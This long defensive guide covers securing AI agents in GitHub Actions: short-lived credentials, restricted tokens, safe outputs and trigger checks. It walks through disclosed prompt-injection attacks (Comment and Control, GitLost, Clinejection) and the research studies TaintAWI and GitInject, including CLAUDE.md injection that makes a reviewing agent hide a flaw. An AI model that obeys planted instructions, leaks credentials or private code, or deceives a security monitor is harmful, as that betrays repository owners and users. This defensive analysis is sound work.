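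A condition on `event_name` works without knowing the subject. Suzuki, in *Secure GitHub Actions by pull_request_target*, uses one to give pull-request runs a cloud account that can only read, while pushes to main get an account that can also write. For AWS, he also has to make GitHub include the event in the subject. His advice is for private repositories without forks, and it predates GitHub's change to always take the workflow from the default branch. That change prevents the attack his additional check on the target branch guarded against, in which somebody adds a malicious workflow to a feature branch and opens a pull request against it.

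The Rust programming language's public package registry, crates.io, blocks jobs triggered by `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run` from publishing packages through federation (Rust Blog, *crates.io*, 2026). acme's repair agent depends on `workflow_run`, so it could not publish there. A federation rule can't check which workflow triggered the agent, because GitHub has no claim for that. acme therefore has to specify in the workflow file that only the nightly build of main can start the agent. Otherwise a build of a stranger's pull request could also start it, with a token that satisfies every condition in the rule.

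### When names change hands

Most claims identify a repository by its name, and names can pass to new owners. If acme gives up its organisation name but forgets to delete the federation rule, somebody else can register the name, create a repository called shop, and get tokens with the old subject. Astrix, which secures accounts used by programs, published research by Tal Skverer on cloud identities that outsiders could take over this way.

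GitHub addresses this by adding permanent numbers to the subject, which then begins `repo:acme@123456/shop@456789`. GitHub (2026) applies the new format to repositories created after 15 July 2026, and to older ones when somebody renames or transfers them. Other repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in. A rename can therefore lock out an agent that has worked for months, because it changes the subject's format as well as the repository name in it. The UK Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* reports that Microsoft recommends that its cloud customers move their existing rules to the new format.

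GitHub's first attempt, in April 2026, joined the name and number with a hyphen, which organisation names can also contain. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* describes how anyone could register an organisation called, for example, acme-123456, leave it on the old format, and wait for acme to adopt the new one. Both organisations would then produce identical subjects, each with a genuine signature from GitHub. The researcher tested this with his own organisations and reported it on 24 April, and GitHub disabled the feature about an hour later. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real target. GitHub now uses @ as the separator, which can't appear in a GitHub name.

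PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, would have been immune because it ignores the subject and compares the owner's number, which GitHub provides as a separate claim. This is a good reason to include `repository_id` in acme's rule. Including it matters even more for a mapping that follows OpenAI's example, which checks the `repository`, `ref` and `workflow_ref` claims but not the subject. Those claims still contain only names, so the new subject format doesn't protect such a mapping from a new owner of the old name.

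### What an agent or a thief can still do

The OIDC token expires after about five minutes, but Anthropic notes that the service issuing it remains available for the whole job. An agent with a shell can normally read the service's address and password from the runner's environment and request any number of tokens. It can request them for services other than the model provider, because whoever makes the request chooses the audience. If acme's AWS account trusts every job on the main branch of acme/shop, the repair agent can request a token for AWS and get whatever access acme meant for deployments. To know what an agent can reach, acme would have to check every service that trusts its repository.

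Long jobs make it harder to keep the password for GitHub's token service off the runner while the agent is working. Suppose the repair agent works for half an hour and the workflow saves a single OIDC token in a file at the start. After about eight minutes, Anthropic's library tries to renew the access token and reads the file again. By then the OIDC token has expired, and Anthropic would refuse it anyway because by default it accepts each one only once. The library keeps using the old access token until about thirty seconds before it expires, then stops with an error. To prevent this, the workflow must keep requesting new OIDC tokens, and it needs the password on the runner to do so.

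acme can reduce the exposure by granting `id-token: write` only to the job that needs it, and by naming the workflow in its AWS rules as well. A more thorough solution is to keep these credentials outside the container in which the agent runs.

A stolen access token works until it expires, so a thief who takes one from acme's repair job gets about ten minutes of model use at acme's expense, whereas a stolen API key might go unnoticed for months. Anthropic will refuse a stolen OIDC token if the job has already exchanged it. If the thief exchanged it first, the job's own exchange would fail, which would give acme a sign that something was wrong.

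Federation is weakest against an agent that misuses its own identity. If a prompt injection gets the repair agent to spend an hour on a stranger's problem, every token it obtains is valid and every request comes from the correct account. Anthropic's logs record each token exchange and request under that account, which helps acme find out afterwards what happened but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic says federation "is not a complete security solution on its own" and that it depends on the company that signs the tokens. It depends just as much on acme's control of its main branch, since anyone who can change the repair workflow there can use the repair account.

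Federation can also supply credentials for GitHub. Chainguard, a software security company, documents a service called Octo STS that exchanges an OIDC token for a GitHub token lasting one hour. A policy file specifies which jobs qualify and what the token may do. If acme later wanted the repair agent to work across several repositories, it could use Octo STS instead of storing a GitHub App's private key as a secret. Chainguard recommends matching exact subjects in these policies too.

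### SPIFFE for an organisation's own runners

All of this relies on GitHub to identify the job. An organisation that runs builds on its own machines can identify each job itself with SPIFFE, an open standard for giving identities to programs. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) proposes using SPIFFE in build pipelines.

Under SPIFFE, each program has a name that looks like a web address and includes its organisation and role. SPIRE, the software that implements the standard, consists of a central server and a helper program on every machine. The server first verifies the machine, for example through a security chip or information from the cloud provider. When a program asks for an identity, the helper checks its attributes from outside, such as its container image, its location on disk or its account in Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. If these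 match an entry that an administrator has registered, the program receives a signed document with its name. One version of the document follows the OIDC format, and both OpenAI and Anthropic accept it in place of a GitHub token.

SPIRE is useful for agents because it identifies individual programs, whereas GitHub's permission covers everything on the job's runner. An administrator could register the container that forwards requests to the model and leave the agent's container unregistered. The agent would then not receive an identity if it asked for one. This only works if the containers are properly separated, since an agent that can run commands in the registered container can also obtain that container's identity.

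Avirneni argues mainly that SPIFFE works better at scale, because each CI system describes its jobs differently and rules based on repositories and branches break when somebody reorganises them. A SPIFFE name can stay the same across GitHub, GitLab and several clouds. It also works for direct encrypted connections in which both programs prove who they are, which GitHub's tokens don't support. But his paper is a design argument and contains no measurements. He also says little about the work of running the server, maintaining a helper on every machine and registering each program. Administrators still have to write rules at the model provider.

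SPIFFE can also lose information that a GitHub token provides, such as which branch is being built. If the same container image builds both main and feature branches, SPIRE identifies both builds as the same program. The organisation would need separate runners for trusted branches, or some other fact that SPIRE could use to distinguish the builds.

SPIFFE is worth adopting mainly for an organisation that already uses SPIRE for its production systems, or that has several CI systems and wants one set of identities for all of them. Running one's own machines isn't enough reason, because GitHub also issues OIDC tokens to jobs on self-hosted runners, with a claim that identifies the kind of runner. acme has one repository on GitHub's machines, so adopting SPIFFE would mean maintaining a server to replace tokens that GitHub already provides.

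## Limiting what the agent's token, tools and network access allow

Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use credentials stolen from an agent's job, but they don't restrict what the agent does during its run. acme sets those restrictions in the workflow file, which limits the job token's permissions, the tools the agent can call and the internet addresses it can contact. Starting with nothing allowed and adding only what turns out to be missing is safer, because a run that lacks a permission fails and somebody fixes it, whereas an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until an attacker uses it.

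### Starting from nothing

acme first sets `permissions: {}` at the top of the workflow file, which removes every permission from the job token. It then adds read scopes one at a time and runs the workflow after each. GitHub has separate scopes for code, issues, pull requests, discussions, workflow runs, packages and several other kinds of material, and a scope that the file doesn't mention stays off. Agentic Workflows also accepts `read-all`, a shorthand that GitHub suggests for workflows that inspect a repository. It would give acme's agents far more than they need. That matters little in a public repository, where strangers can read most of the material anyway, but acme might later copy the workflow into a private one.

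The token should also reach only one repository. A job token already does this. If acme used a GitHub App, it would have to name acme/shop in each token request. Some tasks need to write to other repositories, and then the wider token should go to the job that writes rather than to the agent. In GitHub's *Example* of issue tracking across repositories, the agent's job can only read code, and the workflow uses a separately stored token to create the issue in the other repository.

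A job usually begins with `actions/checkout`, GitHub's action for copying the repository onto the runner. By default, it saves the job token on the disk so that later Git commands can use it. An agent that can read files may find the token there, even if nobody passed it to the agent. acme prevents this by setting `persist-credentials: false` in the checkout step. Later steps then can't use a saved token to push code, which the agent's job shouldn't do anyway. The setting removes only the copy on disk, so the agent still has the token if the workflow also puts it in an environment variable.

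Next, acme lists the permitted tools in Claude Code Action's `--allowedTools` parameter. The triage agent needs a tool that reads issues and one that requests a label. It doesn't need a shell, and giving it one would make the rest of the list almost pointless, because a shell can read files, change them and make web requests even if acme hasn't permitted separate tools for those tasks. The repair agent needs a shell to run the tests, so acme has to rely mainly on the token, the network list and the container in which the agent runs.

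Many of an agent's other tools come from programs it contacts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside software. One such program may offer dozens of operations. In the design GitHub describes for Agentic Workflows, the workflow's author lists the permitted operations, and the system blocks the rest. An agent could then read issues and search code through GitHub's MCP server without being able to delete a repository.

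The last list contains network addresses. Ordinary workflows have no such list by default, so acme would have to install a firewall on the runner. Agentic Workflows has a firewall built in, and an entry in its list can be a single domain or a named bundle. The `defaults` bundle covers basic infrastructure such as certificates, while `python` and `node` cover the registries from which Python and JavaScript projects download packages. The triage agent needs only `defaults`. If acme/shop is a JavaScript project, the repair agent also needs `node` to install what the tests require.

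A network allowlist can't stop data from leaving through a site it permits. If acme allowed a site where anyone can post text, an agent could publish a credential there without violating the allowlist. The repair agent's allowlist should therefore include the registries the agent downloads from and leave out general-purpose sites that a developer might find useful.

The table shows the permissions that remain. The job that runs the agent can't change anything in the repository. A separate job writes the changes after the agent has finished.

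| Agent | Job | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Agent's job | `contents: read` | Agentic Workflows copies the repository to the runner before the agent starts |
| Triage | Agent's job | `issues: read` | The agent looks up issues and their labels |
| Triage | Agent's job | `id-token: write` | The job obtains its short-lived credential for Claude |
| Triage | Writing job | `issues: write` | The job attaches the label |
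| Repair | Agent's job | `contents: read` | The agent reads the source code |
| Repair | Agent's job | `actions: read` | The agent reads the log of the failed build |
| Repair | Agent's job | `id-token: write` | The job obtains its short-lived credential for Claude |
| Repair | Writing job | `contents: write` | The job puts the correction on a new branch |
| Repair | Writing job | `pull-requests: write` | The job opens the pull request |

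If acme used Copilot, `copilot-requests: write`, which doesn't let a job change the repository either, would replace `id-token: write`.

Two of the permissions are broader than acme would like. GitHub has no permission for labels alone, and `issues: write` also lets a job create issues and post comments. `contents: write` isn't limited to new branches. acme therefore needs something other than the token to restrict the triage agent to labels and the repair agent to one branch. However, the repair agent can't use the job token to rewrite the workflow that governs it, because the permission to change workflow files is one that GitHub reserves for Apps.

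### Separating reading from writing

The agent has to read strangers' text, but a separate job can change the repository. OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex already used a second job to apply the labels, but its script accepted the first job's output without checking it. GitHub Agentic Workflows adds checks between the two jobs and also keeps credentials away from the agent.

Before any issue arrives, acme writes its instructions and settings in a text file, and a compiler turns them into an ordinary workflow, which GitHub calls the lock file. In the default strict mode, the compiler refuses write permissions for the agent's job (apart from special cases such as `id-token`), requires a network list and rejects wildcard domains. It also replaces each action's version name with the identifier of one exact version, so the action's owner can't later substitute different code. acme can run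 additional security scanners during compilation. A prompt injection can't change these settings during a run because the compiler has already fixed them.

The agent runs in a container, a closed-off environment on the runner with its own view of files and network. GitHub aimed to give agents no access to secrets, so Agentic Workflows moves credentials out of the job's environment variables and configuration files into other containers that the agent can't inspect. One of these, the MCP gateway, holds the credentials for outside tools and passes on the agent's requests. The agent can therefore read an issue through GitHub's MCP server without receiving the token.

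An API proxy also keeps the language model's credential away from the agent. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the credential and forwards the request to the model's provider. A stranger who takes control of the agent can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere. But GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't check which program inside the agent's container is calling it. Any code that runs there can send requests to the model at acme's expense until the job ends.

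All other traffic has to pass through a firewall that enforces the network list. The setup program drops its permission to change the firewall's rules before it starts the agent, so the agent doesn't inherit it.

The container makes coding harder because agents that repair software need compilers, package managers and other programs. To avoid installing these a second time inside the container, GitHub chose to show the agent the runner's existing files, mostly as read-only copies, and to hide selected folders behind empty ones. GitHub describes this as a trade-off between security and usefulness, and says the agent can read and change the runner's home folder in this mode. If an earlier step saves a password there, the agent could read it.

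The agent requests changes through a tool that only records the requests, which GitHub calls safe outputs. After the agent stops, software checks whether the workflow's author permitted this kind of change, whether the agent has asked for too many, and whether the content includes unwanted material such as secrets or links. A separate job then makes the remaining changes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists default limits of one new pull request or one comment per run, and five calls to the tool that adds labels.

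### One label request from start to finish

These settings would suit acme's triage agent, although the real list of labels would be longer:

```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
  id-token: write
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
tools:
  github:
    toolsets: [issues]
safe-outputs:
  add-labels:
    allowed: [bug, question, feature-request]
    max: 1
```

Suppose a customer opens an issue to report that the "Pay" button does nothing. The customer mentions one of acme's developers by username and links to a screenshot on an image-sharing site.

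A preliminary job checks whether the person who opened the issue may start the agent and whether the workflow has passed any end date acme set. Most of acme's issues come from strangers, so acme has to configure the check to allow them.

A second job cleans the text. It alters the developer's username so that copying the text doesn't notify them, and replaces the link with "(redacted)" because the image-sharing site isn't on the network list. It also makes HTML tags harmless and cuts anything over half a megabyte. None of these steps removes a plain English instruction to the agent to do something else.

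The agent's job then copies the repository, starts the containers and gives the agent its instructions and the cleaned text. The agent sends both to Claude through the proxy. It may also look up other issues through the MCP gateway. In public repositories, the gateway hides anything written by people who aren't owners, members or collaborators. According to GitHub, this filter applies to what the agent fetches with a tool, whereas the text of the new issue comes from the cleaning job. acme can therefore leave the filter on, and the agent will still receive the issue it has to label but no other text from strangers.

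Claude concludes that the customer has found a bug, and the agent calls the labeling tool. The tool writes the request to a file and returns an identifier to confirm that it did, but the issue still has no label. When the agent finishes, the job searches its files for known secret values, blanks out all but the first three characters of any it finds, and uploads the result.

Another job, which has no write permission, then uses a second AI agent to look for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy breaches. This agent runs on the same kind of model as the first but has instructions focused on security. If it reports a threat, the workflow stops and the issue stays unlabelled.

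Otherwise the writing job starts with the `issues: write` permission. Its program treats the request as data. It confirms that acme permits the agent to add labels, that there is only one request and that "bug" is on the list, and then attaches the label. A final job writes a summary of the run.

Suppose the issue had told the agent to post acme's model credential in a comment. The agent couldn't have found the credential in its container, and no job would have posted the comment, since acme permits only labels. The worst the stranger could do to the repository is get an issue mislabeled, though they could still waste acme's money on model use.

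### When credentials and untrusted text share a process

The Comment and Control attack, made public in April 2026, depended on the single trust domain that GitHub's container is meant to divide. Security engineer Aonan Guan found it with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. It worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

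According to Guan's disclosure, which ThreatCluster republished, Anthropic's tool inserted the title of a pull request directly into Claude's instructions. It also started Claude without a list of permitted or forbidden tools, and the new process inherited the job's environment, including its credentials. An outsider could therefore use a title to steer a program that had access to the project's secrets.

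The agent could write the stolen data into a comment or a commit, where the attacker could read it on GitHub, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive it. A list of allowed network destinations does little to stop this, because an agent that works on GitHub normally has to communicate with GitHub.

GitHub's agent had more protection than the other two. The Register's account, republished by ThreatCluster, describes a filter that removed sensitive environment variables, a secret scanner, and a firewall. Guan said he had bypassed all three. This is a reason to keep a credential out of the agent's environment altogether, rather than put it there and try to stop it from leaking.

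According to the same account, the researchers got Gemini's agent to publish its own API key on an issue, and Google credited them and paid a $1,337 bounty. The vendors paid bounties but didn't publish security advisories or assign CVE numbers, which are used to track known flaws, so a team that relies on such notices to decide when to update would not have received any.

With Agentic Workflows, the proxy would have kept the model key out of the agent's process. In an ordinary workflow, acme can remove the other secrets from the triage agent's job and deny the agent a shell, but the program that calls the model still needs a credential. If acme can't put that credential in a separate container or process, it should at least use one that expires within minutes.

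### When the agent can read private code and post in public

GitLost, which Noma Security's research group Noma Labs disclosed in July 2026, affected Agentic Workflows itself. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes a workflow that started when somebody assigned an issue, a routine step in many projects. The agent read the issue's title and description and replied with a comment. SecurityWeek adds that the workflow could read both the organisation's public and private repositories. An attacker with no access to the organisation could write an issue in a public repository and get the agent to copy private material into its comment.

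The safe-output system worked as configured, since the author had permitted a comment and the agent requested one. A scan for secrets will recognise a known password, but it will not catch confidential source code or a business plan, which contain no string for it to match. The mistake was to give wide read access and the ability to write publicly to an agent that strangers could address, the combination Willison warns about.

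A job token for a public repository can't read the organisation's private ones, so somebody must have given this workflow a stronger credential. The acme triage agent has no such credential. It also can't post comments, so even if someone gave it access to a private repository by mistake, it couldn't leak the contents in a comment.

An administrator can stop the leak described in The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* by limiting the agent's token to one repository or by sending the output somewhere private. The article reports that GitHub had not documented the flaw at the time, and that Noma believes no code fix is possible. Noma is right that GitHub can't patch a model so that it never follows a planted instruction.

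In its earlier account of the design, GitHub announced plans for more general rules based on whether material is public or private and who wrote it. The filter on outsiders' text is a rule based on who wrote the material. It may not have helped here, because it covers what an agent fetches with its tools, and the attack text was in the issue that the workflow handled. A rule based on visibility would address GitLost more directly, by blocking a public comment from an agent that has just read a private repository.

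### When an agent's job shares a cache with a release job

Cline, an open-source coding agent with millions of installations, had restricted the job token of its triage workflow, but an attacker could still use an issue to reach Cline's release credentials. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan traced the weakness to GitHub's cache, which lets a job reuse files from an earlier run instead of downloading them again. Every workflow that runs on the default branch can read and write the same cache, even if its file never mentions caching.

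Cline added the triage agent on 21 December 2025. Anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue, and the issue's title went into the agent's instructions. The agent could run shell commands, edit files and browse the web. In tests on his own copy of the repository, Khan got the agent to run an outsider's code every time, and that code could then replace files in the cache.

Cline's nightly release workflow loaded its software dependencies from this cache. Willison (2026) explains that it used the same cache key as the triage workflow. Code that an attacker planted through the triage job would therefore run overnight in a job that held the credentials for publishing Cline's nightly version. The registries didn't distinguish the nightly version from the main one, so the attacker could also use those credentials to publish an update to all users.

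Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline. He went public on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed its AI triage and review workflows, stopped using the cache in workflows that hold release credentials, and began replacing the credentials. It later called its response time unacceptable.

While replacing its exposed token for npm, the main JavaScript package registry, Cline deleted the wrong one, so the exposed token continued to work. On 17 February, somebody used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was that the package also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. The altered package remained available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

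The evidence doesn't prove that the triage agent caused that release, though many retellings treat it as proven. Khan demonstrated that an outsider could take over the triage agent, and that a route led from there to the release job. He also found signs that somebody had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He called the triage workflow the most obvious way in, but he wasn't certain, and SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief obtained the token.

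He recommended that Cline limit the triage agent to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. Release jobs should build without the cache, because saving a few minutes isn't worth the risk. Nightly versions should have their own package names and credentials that can't publish the main version. Cline had required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but a thief with the nightly credentials could bypass this by publishing directly.

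acme should apply the advice about caches even if it uses Agentic Workflows. In the sequence that GitHub publishes, the agent's job loads a cache at the start and saves one at the end, before the second AI agent examines anything. The container may prevent an agent from tampering with that cache, but acme has no need to depend on it. A release job that downloads its dependencies afresh is safe from this attack whichever agent runs beforehand.

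### What a safe output can still do

"Safe" refers to how GitHub carries out a request, and a permitted request can still be wrong. The triage agent might label a serious security problem as a question, and nobody would look at it for a week. The repair agent might submit a fix that passes the tests but introduces a flaw. Counting the requests and checking their format won't reveal either mistake.

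The second AI agent might detect the attack, and acme can add its own instructions or conventional scanners for secrets and unsafe code. But the second agent is a weaker safeguard than the separation of permissions. It examines the first agent's output and instructions, which may include the attacker's text, and it normally uses the same kind of model, so text that deceives the first agent may well deceive the second.

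Only some kinds of output wait for a person's approval before they take effect. A pull request waits for somebody to accept it, but comments, labels and new issues appear at once. GitHub also offers outputs that edit a release's description, start other workflows or, in an experimental feature, merge a pull request after it meets certain conditions. Another lets an agent approve a workflow run that is waiting for permission. If acme gave an agent this output, tests on a pull request that the job token opened would no longer need a person's approval.

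If a workflow's settings don't mention safe outputs, Agentic Workflows lets the agent create one issue per run. This is convenient for an agent that writes reports, but in a public repository anyone can read the issue. An agent that reads confidential material should have `create-issue: false`.

For tasks that GitHub doesn't support directly, an author can write a custom job to handle the agent's requests. The job can hold any permission or secret the author gives it, and GitHub's built-in checks can't determine what its script will do. If the script inserts the agent's words into a command, a stranger who can influence those words may be able to run code in a job with write access. The compiler prevents some mistakes, such as reading the system's internal files, but it can't determine whether a custom script is safe. acme avoids this risk by using only built-in outputs.

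Settings in the workflow file can't prevent every failure. The protections all depend on the containers and the runner's operating system, and GitHub acknowledges that the higher layers may not hold if these fail. They also don't cover covert channels, such as leaking data through the pattern of permitted actions. If one change in a series fails, GitHub's rules stop later requests that depend on it, but the system can't undo the earlier changes.

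### The cost in time, money and usefulness

GitHub says safe outputs add one extra job. The full sequence adds several more, because the preliminary checks, text cleaning, second AI agent and summary each run in their own job. Each job takes time to start, so a label that a single script could attach in seconds may take minutes. Every project pays for the second AI agent's use of the model, and a private project would also pay for the extra runner time.

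Safe outputs also prevent the repair agent from seeing how its correction does in the project's full test suite. If the agent could push the correction itself, it could watch those tests and try again after a failure. With safe outputs, it has already stopped by the time the pull request exists, so it has to run whatever tests it can inside the container and submit its best attempt. Some tests may not run there, for instance if they need a password for a test database or contact an address that acme hasn't permitted.

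The trade-off is clearly worthwhile for triage, because nobody needs a label within seconds and the task requires no secrets, no shell and almost no internet access. Isbarov and colleagues call agents that read untrusted content with elevated permissions a natural target, and acme's triage agent can do its job without those permissions.

The repair agent loses more, although the full set of tests can still run on its pull request the next morning. If too many attempts fail because the agent couldn't run an important test, acme should try supplying a test database with invented data and no password before it puts a real credential in the container.

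## Deciding who can start the agent and whose text it follows

The limits in acme's workflow file apply once a run has started. The trigger determines who can start a run and largely determines whose text and files the agent finds.

### What each trigger lets in

The table covers the usual triggers in a public repository. Secrets are available only if the workflow refers to them. The last column shows what `actions/checkout` copies to the runner by default.

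| Trigger | Who can cause a run | Secrets | Code on the runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| `schedule` | Nobody; GitHub starts it at a set time | Yes | Default branch |
| `workflow_dispatch` (manual start) | Anyone with write access | Yes | The branch that person selects |
| `push` | Anyone with write access | Yes | The commit they pushed |
| `issues` | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes | Default branch |
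| `issue_comment` | Anyone with a GitHub account | Yes | Default branch |
| `pull_request` | Anyone with a GitHub account, through a fork | Not for forks | The default branch merged with the proposed change |
| `pull_request_target` | The same people, where the repository permits this trigger | Yes | Default branch |
| `workflow_run` | Whoever or whatever started the earlier workflow | Yes | Default branch |

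When somebody pushes a commit, GitHub uses the workflow file in that commit. Anyone who can push to a branch can therefore rewrite the workflow and run the new version, as GitHub (2026) acknowledged when it introduced central rules for triggers. In a fork pull request, the workflow file may come from a stranger. GitHub's *Uso seguro de pull_request_target* gives this as the reason these workflows get a read-only token and no secrets.

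Those restrictions also stop most agents from working, because an agent without a model credential can't call its model. A team that wants automatic reviews of outsiders' changes may turn to `pull_request_target`, which provides secrets. Some teams also make the job fetch and run the outsider's code, for example because their tests need a private package registry. GitHub calls an attack through such a job a "pwn request".

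GitHub advises inspecting code fetched from a fork only as data and never executing it. This is hard to ensure with an agent, because its software may load a file from the fork as instructions before anyone runs a build.

Since 18 June 2026, the newest version of `actions/checkout` has refused to fetch a fork's code in these runs unless the workflow's author sets an option called `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`. A job can still fetch the same code with Git commands, and the change doesn't protect workflows that start from a comment (GitHub, 2026). According to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*, workflows that follow a major version such as v4 have received the change automatically, while those pinned to an exact version need an update. Pinning protects a project from a malicious release, but here it also delays a security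 fix.

GitHub also stops `pull_request_target` runs from writing to the default branch's cache, which blocks the kind of tampering Khan demonstrated at Cline. GitHub describes this protection for `pull_request_target`, but Cline's triage agent started when someone opened a new issue.

### Checking the caller

A workflow that anyone can trigger needs its own check on who triggered it, and Agentic Workflows includes one by default. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, only people with write access or higher can start an agent through a push, an issue or a pull request, and GitHub cancels anyone else's run with a warning. The workflow's author can restrict access further to maintainers, or remove the check with `roles: all`, which GitHub calls high risk in a public repository. Agentic Workflows also blocks pull requests from forks unless the workflow's author allows particular forks,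 such as those of a trusted organisation. It identifies forks by the repository's permanent number, so renaming a repository doesn't bypass this check.

Claude Code Action and Codex Action have settings for who may call them. With other packages, whoever writes the workflow usually has to add that restriction. Cline's published example had none and responded to any comment that mentioned @cline. Isbarov and colleagues used an issue to make that agent list its owner's private repositories in all five runs. Limiting the trigger to members and owners would have kept outsiders from starting the agent.

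An administrator can also set rules for a whole repository or organisation that apply regardless of what is in the workflow files. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes two kinds, both in public preview. Actor rules list the people, roles and Apps that may start workflows, and event rules list the permitted triggers. An administrator can first run the rules in a trial mode that shows what they would block. By default, everyone with write access can start workflows, but an actor rule could let a contributor push code without being able to run it.

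A workflow that checks who starts the agent can still give it instructions written by someone else. In GitLost, the workflow started when somebody assigned an issue, but the harmful instruction was in the issue's text, which an outsider could write. Only people with write access can start Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's agent for coding tasks that developers assign, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments, that a developer would not notice when assigning an issue. The agent still has to read the issue's visible text, because it describes the task.

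### How outside text reaches agents and scripts

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published PromptPwnd, a report on agents in GitHub workflows that could run shell commands or edit a repository. In Aikido's cases, text in issues, pull requests or commits could make these agents leak secrets or change the repository without authorisation. Wang and colleagues, who describe PromptPwnd as a forerunner of their own study, studied how common the problem was and published their results in May 2026.

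They call the flaw agentic workflow injection and distinguish two patterns. In the first, prompt-to-agent, a stranger's text enters the agent's prompt and the agent misuses its own tools. In the second, prompt-to-script, the text influences the model's reply, and a later script acts on that reply with the workflow's permissions. The second pattern can occur with any model whose output a script uses without checking, even if no agent is involved.

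GitHub's template for summarising new issues had the prompt-to-script flaw. It inserted the model's summary directly into a shell command, so a summary containing certain punctuation could end the intended text and make the shell run the rest as commands. GitHub corrected the template in late February 2026, but 93 of the workflows the study reported still used the old version.

An official Google example workflow shows that a safe trigger isn't enough. The workflow triaged issues on a schedule, so a stranger didn't need to start it. It sent the text of issues to Gemini to choose labels, then passed the reply to a script. The script checked the labels but not the issue numbers, so an instruction in one issue could change the labels on a different issue or pull request. Google has since fixed the example.

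To find such flaws, the researchers wrote TaintAWI, a program that analyses workflow files without running them. It marks every field that a stranger can fill in, such as an issue's title, and follows the contents through variables, scripts and later jobs. If marked text reaches a model's prompt, TaintAWI marks the model's reply too. It reports a flaw when marked text enters an agent's prompt, or when a marked reply reaches a command that can change something, unless a check on the caller would keep strangers out. Telling the model to ignore prompt injection doesn't count as a check, because the model receives that instruction alongside the attack.

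TaintAWI reported 519 flaws in the 13,392 workflows from the researchers' search. The researchers reviewed every report by hand and judged 496 of them exploitable. Of these, 343 were previously unknown, and the other 153 had already been reported by others but not fixed. The researchers acknowledge that this kind of analysis can overstate the danger, for instance when a workflow no longer runs or the secret it refers to is unavailable.

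TaintAWI can also miss flaws. The researchers checked 400 workflows that other scanners had flagged and TaintAWI had not, and found 13 genuine cases. The best of the other scanners detected 78 of the 496 confirmed flaws. These scanners missed flaws mainly because they stopped at the prompt and didn't follow the model's reply. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 flaws were ones it had found.

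Most of the confirmed cases involve a model call rather than an agent. The prompt-to-script pattern appears in 419 cases and the prompt-to-agent pattern in 103, and 26 cases show both. GitHub's AI Inference action, which only sends a prompt to a model and returns the reply, accounts for 393 cases. Issue text was the most common source and played a part in 429 cases.

Only 21 of the 1,033 AI-related actions that the researchers examined had an explicit setting for who may call them. This figure makes the gap look wider than it is in practice, because 301 of the 1,033 didn't use a language model at all and the most popular action, Claude Code Action, does have such a setting. The setting seems to make a large difference:

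| Action | Setting for who may call it | Workflows in the study | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Action | Yes | 5,212 | 13 |
| Codex Action | Yes | 492 | 14 |
| Gemini CLI Action | No | 244 | 31 |
| AI Inference | No | 795 | 393 |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of defaults, because the faulty GitHub template accounts for some of the AI Inference cases and projects use the four actions for different tasks. But other results from the study also suggest that defaults matter. Outside text could reach a prompt or a script in 881 workflows, and 362 of them had an effective check. The action supplied a check in 335 of those, while the workflow's author had added one in only 56 (some had both). An author can also undo a default. OpenAI's labelling workflow for Codex, for example, permitted every user to call the action.

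The researchers suggest giving the agent only the issue's number and letting it look up the text with a restricted command, to keep the text separate from the maintainer's instructions. They don't measure how much this helps, and the agent still reads the same words. They also recommend checking a model's reply against a fixed list before a script uses it, which is more dependable because the check doesn't rely on the model.

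Maintainers have been slow to respond. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, but 102 of the affected repositories had no private channel for security reports. They formally reported the other 85 and received 26 responses. In 24 of those, maintainers accepted or fixed the flaw.

### When the agent loads a stranger's file as its instructions

TaintAWI can't show whether a model would obey the text that reaches it. Isbarov and colleagues tested this with GitInject, first published in June 2026 and revised later that year. For each test, GitInject creates a real GitHub repository, installs a workflow, and submits the attack as an issue or pull request. After the run finishes, it checks the result, such as whether a credential appeared in a comment, and deletes the repository. For attacks that aimed only to make a review miss a problem, a language model judged the results and the researchers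 checked its verdicts.

The tests covered eleven attacks on workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, with five runs for each model. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded. Testing on real repositories matters because a simulated machine may lack the credentials that GitHub leaves on a runner. Of 14 attack paths that worked on GitHub, the best of three existing simulators predicted four, and the other two predicted none.

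The most serious attacks used configuration-file injection. Claude Code Action instructs Claude to follow the repository's CLAUDE.md file, and the software for Codex and Gemini loads similar files, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md. Developers use these files to explain a project's conventions, and the agent receives them as its operator's instructions before it reads the pull request. Under the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, the files on the runner include the proposed change, so an outsider can give the reviewing agent instructions by adding a CLAUDE.md to a pull request.

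In one test, the pull request added a security check that leaked information through how long it took to compare two secret values. Claude noticed this flaw when the pull request contained nothing else, but when it also included a CLAUDE.md file saying that another team reviewed such comparisons, Claude described them as properly handled and reported only unrelated problems.

Seven of the nine models tested followed both configuration-file attacks. But six of the nine refused every attack in the text of a pull request or issue, excluding denial of wallet. The exceptions were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. When the seven susceptible models were given the same request by both routes, it succeeded through the file and failed through the pull request in ten of 14 comparisons.

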